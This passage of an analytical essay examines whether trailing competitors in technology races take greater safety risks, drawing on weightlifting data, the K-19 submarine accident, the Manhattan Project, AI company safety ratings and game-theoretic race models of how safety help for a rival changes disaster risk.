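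Their most demanding analysis compares each athlete with himself or herself at different points in the same competition, which removes differences in talent and temperament. Athletes took the least risk in first place and the most in sixth, where they attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank below sixth place and disappeared after seventeenth. Risk rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals.

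This is the best evidence for the idea that the competitor most tempted to take risks is the one slightly behind. It also counts against the simple view that competitors take more risks as they become more desperate. A lifter in twentieth place has less to lose than one in sixth, but also has little to gain from a heavier attempt because it is unlikely to bring a medal within reach.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that, at the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when leading, probably because leaders feel more pressure. So leaders failed more often than their choices would suggest, even though they took less risk. Counting accidents in the historical record can therefore give a misleading picture of who was reckless.

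Leaders may also take risks when a rival is close behind. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024), a study of bench-press competitions, links competitors' heavier attempts to pressure from rivals ranked just below them as well as just above.

The evidence from finance is more contested. Mutual funds compete for new investors, who favour last year's winners, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take bigger bets before December. Genakos and Pagliero cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks of 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991. It found that funds that were losing at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were winning. When Jeffrey Busse repeated the test in 2001 with daily returns instead of monthly ones, the effect disappeared. Fund managers, like the owners of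 the insolvent thrifts, are also gambling mostly with other people's money, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about a government that has to live with its own accidents.

### K-19: haste on the trailing side

The Soviet submarine K-19 is the military case that looks most like a gamble by the trailing side. In the late 1950s the United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear forces, a gap that Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, describes in the Cryptologic Almanac's *The Widowmaker*. American submarines armed with Polaris missiles went to sea in the early 1960s, and the Soviet navy had nothing equivalent until 1970. In the meantime it built stopgaps. One was K-19, its first nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, which carried three missiles with a range of only 300 nautical miles. Shipbuilders started work on it in October 1958, and it entered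 service in November 1960.

On 4 July 1961, during an exercise in the North Atlantic, a cooling pipe failed in one of the submarine's two reactors. The reactor shut down, but the fuel kept producing heat and reached 800°C. There was no working emergency cooling system. According to *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996), the crew built one from the drinking-water supply and pipes stripped from other equipment, including the weapons systems. Teams of three welded in the reactor room for five to ten minutes at a time, protected only by raincoats and gas masks. Eight of the 139 crew members soon died of radiation sickness, and some Western sources put the eventual death toll as high as 30.

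Whether this was a gamble depends largely on the missing cooling system. Some of Ølgaard's sources claim that the navy left it out to avoid delaying the submarine, but another claims that K-19 had one that didn't work. The historian Taylor Downing, quoted in InsideHook's *The USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*, also blames haste and the wish to catch up with the United States, but that is a short popular article whose title wrongly calls K-19 the first Soviet nuclear submarine. If the navy left the system out to save time, it gave up safety for speed while it was behind, as the models predict.

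Even so, it doesn't follow that the Soviet leaders were gambling for resurrection, because they weren't facing near-certain defeat. They had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and were building long-range bombers, so a submarine that arrived a year late would have been little more than a disappointment. Ølgaard's sources also attribute the hurry to the navy's wish for experience with a new type of vessel. Several of the failures had no obvious connection to the race. During an early test, faulty gauges allowed the pressure in the reactor to reach about twice its design limit, and the captain didn't report it, so nobody made the repairs. The designers had put the pipe that failed where no one could reach it. When the pressure first began to drop, the captain continued the exercise at full speed.

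Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, thought the accident could have become a disaster for both sides. When he nominated the crew for the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006, he argued that the United States might have mistaken an explosion on board for an attack and started a third world war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) quotes his letter. Such a war was possible, but the actual accident came nowhere near causing one. The crew bore nearly all the harm. Almost no radioactivity escaped from the submarine, and Hanyok writes that the accident went undetected at the time.

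One submarine can't establish a pattern, particularly one that is famous because it went wrong. Comparing the two navies helps a little. Ølgaard considered 35 reports about Soviet or Russian nuclear ships credible, and five about American ones. He knew of no Western nuclear ship that had lost its reactor coolant. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, count six Soviet accidents in which a loss of cooling damaged the fuel.

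The difference is large and fits the prediction, but those totals don't account for fleet size, and Ølgaard warns that accidents on Western ships may be missing because more information has come out about Soviet ones. The leading side had serious accidents too. The American submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, and *Scorpion* sank in 1968, although neither loss seems to have begun with the reactor. The Soviet navy also differed from the American one in industrial quality, training and how freely officers could report problems, and any of these could have caused more accidents even if the two navies had been level.

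### The Manhattan Project: a leader that thought it was behind

The American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is an unusual case of a side that believed it was behind when it was not. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who joined the project were refugees who knew how good German physics was, and they assumed that Germany had a head start. But by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

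The Americans did so on 2 December 1942, in the middle of Chicago. Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the project, had planned to build the reactor in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Enrico Fermi, the physicist leading the experiment, proposed using a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football ground instead. Compton agreed without consulting the university's president, because, he explained in his memoirs, the president would have had to refuse. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Fermi had good reasons to think he could control it, and he had control rods and a team ready to pour a neutron-absorbing solution over the reactor. But Compton accepted a risk to a large city to avoid a delay, when his side was ahead and believed it was losing.

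That fear had limits. In 1942 some of the physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a disaster that everyone would have shared. They carried on after Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that it couldn't happen. In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending human life. In the terms used here, his enmity was well below 1, even towards Nazi Germany, because the disaster was so extreme. People who accept the risk of an experimental reactor may still refuse a much smaller risk of ending human life.

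Fear of being behind explains the project's early haste much better than it explains the final year. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. If fear of losing had been driving the work, the work should have slowed down. Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost no one else did. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. By then the United States wanted to end the war with Japan, and people also kept going because the project was already well under way.

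Two rivals can also both believe they are losing, in which case both may hurry.

### Do trailing AI companies have weaker safety practices?

At first sight, AI companies fit the prediction well. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of independent experts graded nine developers on six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These three also make the most capable models available to the public. Three companies failed. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, scored 0.65 and the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The French company Mistral came last.

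The same three companies led the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), in which the reviewers saw a clear divide between them and the rest. In the roughly seven months between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Those changes can't test the prediction, because two sets of grades don't show whether each company first lost or gained ground in capability and then changed its safety practices.

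Differences in disclosure may explain part of the gap. The grades are based on public documents and a company survey, which only five of the eight companies answered for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025). A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little will get a worse grade than it deserves. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

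Money is another likely cause. A leading company's revenue makes it easier to afford outside testing and a large safety team, so a small developer might do less of both even if it felt no pressure to catch up. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and came sixth in the winter edition. Culture matters too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and they made safety central to the new company when it was still well behind, before it took the lead.

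The effect of law is just as hard to isolate. The three companies that failed are from the United States, China and France, so no single legal system accounts for the bad grades. Mistral finished last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI safety law of the three. This might mean that falling behind matters more than regulation, that the law hasn't yet changed much in practice, or that Mistral publishes less. Ratings of nine companies aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations when there are at least four plausible causes.

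According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that the top three companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as had Meta. The Future of Life Institute notes that the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Competition seems to have loosened restraints at both ends of the ranking, which a theory about laggards alone doesn't explain.

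### How much weight the prediction can bear

The evidence supports a modest version of the prediction, that competitors who are a little behind, with a valuable prize still in reach, tend to take somewhat more risk than they would in the lead. The weightlifting study supports this strongly, the race experiment supports it weakly, and K-19 is at least consistent with it. The stronger claim, that the side behind takes the largest safety risks in a race, has much less support. In the experiment, a rival's latest move mattered more than position, and in Chicago the side that was actually ahead took a safety shortcut.

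None of this evidence tests whether a laggard would knowingly accept a serious chance of a disaster that ruins both sides, which is the hardest part of the theory to test. The prospect of sharing in the disaster should make a laggard more careful than the players in the experiment, who risked only their own winnings. But a government that expects to lose a war has far more at stake than the experiment's £2, which could make it more willing to gamble. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to treat a rival's falling behind as a reason to look for shortened trials, missing safeguards and ignored warnings. A government that finds none of these shouldn't assume that its rival is gambling just because the rival is behind.

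## Estimating what the trailing side does when safety becomes cheaper

Making a rival's weapons safer directly reduces the danger of whatever the rival was already going to do. It also leads to risk compensation, in which the rival responds to the added safety by acting more boldly, and this cancels part or all of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding them because a weapon with no human in the loop might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. If engineers removed some but not all of these errors, a government might decide that the weapons were safe enough to use. Each weapon would be safer, but the government would be fielding weapons it had previously kept out of service.

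Risk compensation is easy to confuse with moral hazard, in which someone else bears the loss, as the federal insurer did for the thrifts. In risk compensation, the laggard still suffers its share of any disaster but takes more risks because disaster has become less likely.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which people do less safety work of their own because others have done it for them. A rival that receives a good testing method might respond in both ways, cancelling its own testing programme and fielding a riskier weapon.

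### How a safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues show how risk compensation can outweigh the direct effect. In one example, the rivals are mildly hostile (an enmity of 0.3) and the leader starts one level of knowledge ahead. The full implementation risk varies, while the risk of fielding the safer version stays at 5 per cent. The two sides change their behaviour when the full implementation risk crosses about 20 per cent and again at about 17 per cent. The paper plots the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, and the percentages in the last column below are calculated from its equations.

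| Full implementation risk | What the two sides do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both field the safer version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader fields the safer version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both field their most capable version | 9.4% |
| 15% | Both always field their most capable version | 16.0% |
| 10% | The same | 10.7% |
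| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

Cutting the full implementation risk from 25 to 15 per cent makes this race more than four times as likely to end in disaster. At 25 per cent, even tied rivals find their most capable version too dangerous to use, so the leader can wait because it would not be so bad if the laggard caught up. At 18 per cent, tied rivals would use that version, so the leader tries to win with the safer version before the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, the laggard is willing to act too.

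Once both sides always field the best they have, neither can respond to a further safety improvement by being bolder, so only the direct effect remains. But the full implementation risk would have to fall to about 3.5 per cent before the race was as safe as it was at the start. That is lower than the 5 per cent the example assumes for the safer version.

Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this pattern for tied rivals (Proposition 1). If the partial risk is low enough and the chance that version 1 fails harmlessly is in a middle range, there is a threshold for the full implementation risk. Above the threshold, nobody uses the most capable version, so the overall chance of disaster is constant. Just below it, the overall chance jumps, then falls steadily as the technology gets safer. In the example, tied rivals face an overall chance of 8.7 per cent above the threshold and about 22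 per cent just below it. The overall chance returns to 8.7 per cent only when the full implementation risk has fallen to about 8 per cent. For a race with a gap, they rely on numerical calculations instead of a proof, and find the same rise and fall over a wide range of values.

The same safety improvement can help one pair of rivals and harm another. At an enmity of 0.6, which Stafford and colleagues also chart, the two thresholds rise to roughly 31 and 34 per cent. These more hostile rivals already field their most capable versions when the full implementation risk is 25 per cent, and their race has a 27 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Cutting the risk to 15 per cent lowers that chance to 16 per cent. For the milder rivals, the same cut raises the chance of disaster from 3.7 to 16 per cent, because they too then field their most capable versions.

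### Helping only the laggard

Proposition 1 covers a fall in risk for both sides, as when someone publishes a discovery that everyone can use. A leader that hands over a method it already uses changes only the laggard's risk. No published model seems to cover this case, so the calculation below is not from Stafford and colleagues' paper. It applies the simplified one-shot condition for gambling, *e*(1 − *σ*1) > *δ*0, to two laggards that differ only in enmity. The help cuts each laggard's full implementation risk from 0.11 to 0.06, while *σ*1, the chance of a harmless failure, stays at 0.86.

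| Enmity | *e*(1 − *σ*1) | Choice before help | Choice after help | Laggard's risk of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Gamble | Gamble | Falls from 11% to 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Wait | Gamble | Rises from 0% to 6% |

The hostile laggard was going to make the attempt anyway, so the help only makes the attempt safer. The milder laggard had held back because of the danger. After the help, the attempt is worth −0.49 to it and waiting is worth −0.50, so it goes ahead.

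Safety help does the most good when the rival is already willing to gamble. A more restrained rival may be holding back because of the danger that the help removes. A government would probably still be inclined to help the restrained rival, which seems more likely to use the help responsibly. With these numbers, the help backfires for laggards with an enmity between about 0.43 and 0.79. A laggard with an enmity of only 0.3 waits both before and after the help.

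The pattern also holds over a whole race. In Stafford and colleagues' full model, with the leader's behaviour held fixed, the same one-sided change lowers the overall chance of disaster from 41 to 24 per cent at an enmity of 0.9, but raises it from 7 to 24 per cent at an enmity of 0.5.

Hostility is only a rough guide to which case applies. If the laggard with an enmity of 0.9 has a one-in-four chance of catching up safely, it waits, but help that cuts its risk to 0.06 would make it gamble, like the milder laggard. The leader therefore needs to know both what its rival is doing now and how much the rival hates losing.

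If a leader can't tell which of the two laggards in the table it faces, it has to consider both outcomes. Helping with safety lowers the risk by 5 percentage points if the rival is already gambling, but raises it by 6 if the rival is cautious. The help therefore lowers the expected risk only if the leader is at least 55 per cent sure that its rival is already gambling. In the full model, the threshold is about 50 per cent. Either threshold is hard to meet because evidence of gambling is usually thin, though it would be lower if some of the cautious rivals were too cautious to change their behaviour.

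The calculation also depends on what happens when the help prevents a disaster. It keeps *σ*1 at 0.86, so every disaster avoided becomes a victory, and the laggard's chance of success rises from 3 to 8 per cent. That might be right for an improvement in target recognition, which makes a weapon both safer and more effective, but it is wrong for a device that shuts down a drone swarm when it starts to malfunction. If the help turns disasters into harmless failures, *σ*1 rises to 0.91 and the chance of success stays at 3 per cent. The hostile laggard still gambles, at the lower risk of 6 per cent, but the laggard with an enmity of 0.5 now waits. The range of enmity in which help backfires shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.79.

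### Why other models disagree about the size of the effect

Jensen and colleagues come closest to modelling one-sided help, since they let the price of computing power fall for only one competitor. When the safety-performance trade-off is strong enough, a small subsidy to one side makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other side can no longer compete and the subsidized side can spend freely on safety. A leader is unlikely to help its rival that much, since the rival would then win the race. The subsidy also pays for chips rather than a testing method.

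*Strategic Implications of AI Safety Research* (February 2021), by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and Emery-Xu, addresses the wider question. Jensen and colleagues cite it for the idea of a safety-performance trade-off. The four later worked with Paolo Bova on a model of competing AI companies, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains through a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company and government about it, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

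In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes a system with any given performance safer. Companies can then keep the same performance and be safer, or accept the old level of risk and build something more capable. Competition pushes them towards building more capable systems, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

This effect stops at what Modeling Cooperation call the performance boundary, where extra performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary has no practical way to be bolder, so a safety improvement always reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary. For more cautious companies, small improvements may achieve nothing, and total safety starts to rise only once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. This matches the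 calculation for the two laggards, in which helping the one already at its limit does more good.

The two accounts disagree about whether a safety improvement is likely to make things worse overall. Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely in practice. In their model it happens only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and one particular formula decides the winner. It happens much more readily in Stafford and colleagues' model, probably in part because their states choose between a few versions of a technology, so a slight change in risk can cause a large change in behaviour. A company that can adjust performance gradually doesn't have to make such a jump. Military decisions can be of either kind. Whether to field autonomous weapons at all is close to a yes-or-no choice, but a commander can extend a drone's operating area a few kilometres at a time.

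*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that faster safety research can make firms less inclined to race. Its two firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety research allows. When that research speeds up, firms that stay within the safe limit can advance more quickly, so they give up less by holding back. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a safety improvement makes a bold act less dangerous today but adds no reward for waiting. Helping a rival become safe sooner might therefore work better than making its unfinished system less risky. But the safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* benefits both firms equally, and even very fast safety research does not rule out a race if the danger is low enough.

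*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts the chance of a catastrophe at 75 per cent when three AI companies race and each spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. Making all three spend 25 per cent lowers the chance only to about 54 per cent. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 per cent. These changes too apply to every competitor at once.

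### Racing drivers and aeroplanes

Trammell's model in *Notes on risk compensation* has only one decision-maker, which makes it easier to see what determines the size of the offset. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, *S*, and an AI company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*). If there is no catastrophe, the company gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it is to go without the system than to have a catastrophe. The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, if this is positive.

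Suppose *k* is 1. With one unit of safety work, the company deploys nothing, so there is no danger. With two units, it chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With four units, it chooses a capability of 3 and the chance falls to 47 per cent. Each time, the company adds enough capability to more than cancel the benefit of the extra safety work. If *k* is zero, it cancels the benefit exactly, and the chance stays at 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does.

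Now suppose that 3 is the most capable system the company can build. Increasing safety work from four units to twelve then raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 47 to 78 per cent, because the company cannot respond by building a more capable system. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made flying much safer, since passengers gain little from a plane that flies recklessly.

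A laggard that holds back accepts defeat, so *k* depends on how bad defeat would be for it. *k* is large for a laggard with low enmity, which can live with losing, and close to zero for one with high enmity. But even a very hostile laggard would cancel the whole benefit of safety help if it could always choose something bolder. Help works on that laggard because it is already using its most powerful weapon and has nothing bolder to choose. This limit may not last, since the laggard will learn how to build better weapons.

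Stock-car racing provides some of the most careful measurements of risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites studies of NASCAR, the American racing series, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010), and describes the evidence of a large effect there as especially strong. Racing is a useful comparison for a technology race because driving slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning, whereas ordinary motorists gain much less from speed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that motorists had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no offset.

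Trammell concludes that measured offsets are usually partial, so making something safer does normally reduce accidents. This is partly because people take time to notice that an activity has become safer and change their habits, and until they do, they get the full benefit. The delay also makes the eventual offset hard to measure, so studies that cover only the first few years may underestimate it.

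This evidence suggests that safety help for a rival will usually do some good, but it comes from activities people were already doing, such as driving. The dangerous case for a leader is a rival that has kept a weapon out of service and might now field it. Early aviation is a closer comparison for that case than NASCAR. A rival's military planners are also likely to study a new safety method closely before adopting it, so the delay might be shorter than it was for motorists.

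### Whether to hold back small advances

Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider waiting to share safety work on powerful weapons with a rival until the work can reduce the risk substantially. They don't say how large the reduction should be. In the full model, halving the risk would not be enough for the laggard with an enmity of 0.5. Help that cuts its full implementation risk from 11 to 6 per cent raises the overall chance of disaster from 7 to 24 per cent. The overall chance returns to 7 per cent only when the help cuts the implementation risk to about 1 per cent.

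The obvious objection to waiting is that a rival already taking risks stays in danger, as does everyone its weapons could harm. Stafford and colleagues accept this, writing that in a race with high enmity, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons, and that making these weapons safer reduces the shared risk.

Waiting can add a lot of risk. Without help, the race involving the laggard with an enmity of 0.9 has a 41 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the leader immediately shares a method that cuts the laggard's risk to 6 per cent, that chance falls to 24 per cent. If the leader instead waits two rounds for the method to improve enough to cut the laggard's risk to 3 per cent, the chance of disaster is about 27 per cent, because there is a 19 per cent chance of a disaster before the help arrives. The leader would do better still to share the first method now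 and the improved one when it is ready. The advice to wait therefore makes sense mainly for a rival that is holding back, and a leader that applies it to every rival will sometimes withhold help where it would do the most good.

Another option is to make less powerful weapons safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that this could encourage states to use them in place of more capable but riskier ones. In their low-enmity race, when the two sides are tied and the full implementation risk is 18 per cent, both field their most capable version and the chance of disaster is about 19 per cent. If the risk of the safer version falls from 5 to 2 per cent, both can switch to it, and the chance of disaster drops to 3.5 per cent. In the model, the laggard in a race with a gap can't switch because it has only one version to field, but a real military usually has more options.

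A leader must also be careful how it describes the help. The laggard with an enmity of 0.5 gambles if it believes its risk is below 7 per cent. If the leader's engineers tell it that their method lowers the risk to 6 per cent when the true figure is 9, it will field a weapon it would have held back had it known the true risk. For the same reason, Trammell recommends choosing safety work whose effectiveness people underestimate. Tests that reveal a weapon's remaining faults can be useful even if they fix nothing, because they may persuade a rival that was about to field the weapon to wait.

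## Estimating how the leader responds when its rival's safety gets cheaper

Helping a laggard with safety may also change what the leader does, even if the leader's technology stays the same. If safety measures slow the laggard less, it becomes a closer competitor, and the leader may cut corners to stay ahead. But the leader also has less to fear from losing to a safer rival, so it might slow down. A government that offers help therefore has to predict how its own armed forces and companies will react.

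### How much safety the leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues work out the leader's choice in the simplest race game when each side knows the other's capability. Let Δ be the gap in capability. A side's score is its capability minus its safety level, so if the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win with any safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, since a system's safety level is the chance that it works. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's system works multiplied by the value of living under a successful rival. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*.

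The leader wins by choosing

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. Any more safety would tempt the laggard to undercut it.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. At this level of enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken only if the gap is at least 0.5.

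The laggard never builds anything, but its plans affect how much safety the leader chooses. It plans for a safety level of 0.2, which gives it the same score as the leader, and the leader wins ties. The game has other equilibria in which the laggard plans for even less safety and forces the leader down as far as 0.2. In those, the laggard is bluffing, because it would rather lose than win with a system that unsafe. In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck, so a bluffing laggard might win. As they reduce the luck toward zero, the leader's choice approaches 0.4 and the laggard's approaches 0.2, which supports Armstrong and colleagues' answer.

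### Giving each side its own safety cost

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety costs both sides the same. Suppose instead that each side has its own safety cost, so that the leader's score is *c*1 − *k*1*s*1 and the laggard's is *c*2 − *k*2*s*2. This extension does not appear in their paper. The laggard can now win with any safety level below (*k*1*s*1 − Δ) / *k*2, and it prefers to lose if that is no more than *s*1(1 − *e*). Rearranging gives the most safety the leader can afford:

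*s*1 = Δ / (*k*1 − *k*2(1 − *e*)),

again up to a maximum of 1. If the denominator is zero or negative, undercutting never pays and the leader can choose complete safety. Setting both costs to 1 gives Δ / *e*, as before.

The table keeps the gap at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and halves the safety cost of whichever side gets help.

| Who gets help | *k*1 − *k*2(1 − *e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's expected payoff |
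|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Laggard only | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Leader only | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |

Helping only the laggard makes a disaster more likely. Without help, the laggard can beat a leader with a safety level of 0.4 only by dropping its own to 0.2, which is no better for it than losing. With help, it can win at almost 0.4, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.27 to stay ahead. The laggard is also worse off, because it still loses and the winner is now more dangerous. It would do better to refuse the help, as long as the leader could see that it had refused.

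Helping only the leader has the opposite effect. With its cost halved, the leader gives up just 0.5 points to be completely safe. The laggard could still win by dropping to a safety level of 0.3, but it would rather accept the 0.5 points it gets from losing to a perfectly safe rival.

Helping the laggard does the most harm when enmity is fairly low. At an enmity of 0.4, halving the laggard's cost raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 71 per cent, while at 0.8 it rises only from 75 to 78 per cent. Help also backfired with milder laggards in the one-shot calculation based on Stafford and colleagues' model, but there the laggard took more risks, whereas here the leader does.

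At an enmity of 1, the help changes nothing, and the chance of disaster stays at 80 per cent. A laggard that thinks defeat is as bad as disaster will give up all its safety if that lets it win. The leader therefore has to stay ahead of a rival with no safety at all, and help with safety makes no difference to such a rival. This is true only while the laggard stays equally far behind. If the help also made the laggard more capable, the gap would shrink and the leader would have to cut its safety further.

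If help cuts the laggard's safety cost by 70 per cent or more, a second equilibrium appears in which the laggard wins with complete safety. The leader could still beat it, but only with a safety level of 0.5 or less. Losing to a perfectly safe rival is also worth 0.5 to the leader, so it has no reason to try.

The dangerous equilibrium remains, however. With a cut of exactly 70 per cent, the leader might still win with a safety level of 0.24, leaving a 76 per cent chance of disaster. Both sides would prefer the safe equilibrium, which is worth 0.5 to the leader instead of 0.24, and 1 to the laggard instead of 0.12. But to reach it, the leader has to trust the laggard to use its advantage carefully. If the leader stood aside and the laggard, still expecting a fight, chose a safety level of 0.12, the leader's expected payoff would be 0.06.

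All of these results depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, making a losing laggard safer prevents no accidents, and the help mainly puts pressure on the leader. If either side can cause a disaster, as seems likely with most military AI, the help can also prevent accidents by a losing laggard, a benefit the table leaves out.

### When luck can decide the race

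The race game also assumes that the side with the higher score always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, a higher score only improves the odds. If the leader's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 10, a lead of 0.2 in the score gives an 88 per cent chance of winning, and at *m* = 20 it gives 98 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the game turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

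Emery-Xu and colleagues give both sides the same safety cost, but separate costs are easy to add to their equations. Unless a side has reached complete safety, its choice then satisfies one of these conditions:

- leader: *mk*1(1 − *p*)(*s*1 − (1 − *e*)*s*2) = 1
- laggard: *mk*2*p*(*s*2 − (1 − *e*)*s*1) = 1

Solving them with the same gap and enmity gives the following chances of disaster. The help again halves the recipient's safety cost.

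| Who gets help | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | 64% | 60% |
| Laggard only | 40% | 69% | 73% |
| Both | 6% | 28% | 20% |
| Leader only | 2% | Under 1% | 0% |

At *m* = 10, helping the laggard makes a disaster less likely, even though only the winner can cause one. The leader's safety level stays close to 0.53. The laggard raises its own from 0.41 to 0.67, and its chance of winning rises from 31 to 50 per cent, so its safety now matters a great deal. The leader is no longer the likelier winner, but its expected payoff stays at about 0.43 because losing has become less dangerous.

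At *m* = 20, the laggard wins less than a third of the time even after the help. It is only slightly safer than before, and the leader cuts its own safety from 0.38 to 0.31, so the overall risk rises. The two effects cancel out at about *m* = 15, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 95 per cent chance of winning.

Even at an enmity of 1, helping the laggard can lower the chance of disaster if luck matters. The laggard doubles its safety, while the leader's safety and chance of winning stay the same. At *m* = 10, this lowers the chance of disaster from 76 to 71 per cent.

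Nobody can measure *m* directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much an extra year of work would achieve. By 1942, the estimates had improved enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, helping a laggard is more likely to provoke the leader late in a race, when each side can see what it would gain by cutting corners.

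The leader's response also depends on what it knows about its rival's capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may take fewer risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that those who learn they are close cut safety sharply. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

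In Armstrong and colleagues' version, where the higher score always wins, this knowledge can make disaster more likely. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 3.2, the average chance of disaster rises from about 8 to 18 per cent if each side also knows its rival's capability. Safety help can reveal this information, because engineers who help a rival test its weapons learn how good those weapons are. A leader that finds its rival closer than it expected may start to take more risks with safety for that reason alone.

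A leader can also misjudge the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the race to build intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while they had 40. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. This is good evidence that a leader may hurry because it thinks it is behind, but weaker evidence about safety, since a large arsenal isn't necessarily built carelessly.

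### A leader that pauses

A leader worried about safety might pause instead of racing with fewer precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, explains when this makes sense. In its model, two firms can change speed or pause at any time, and the safe limit is the point where the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the trailing firm always goes at full speed. The leader may go some distance past the safe limit, but then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the two firms draw level and are not too far past the limit, they wait for safety research to catch up and then advance together at its pace. If safety research is very far behind, waiting isn't worthwhile and the leader keeps racing.

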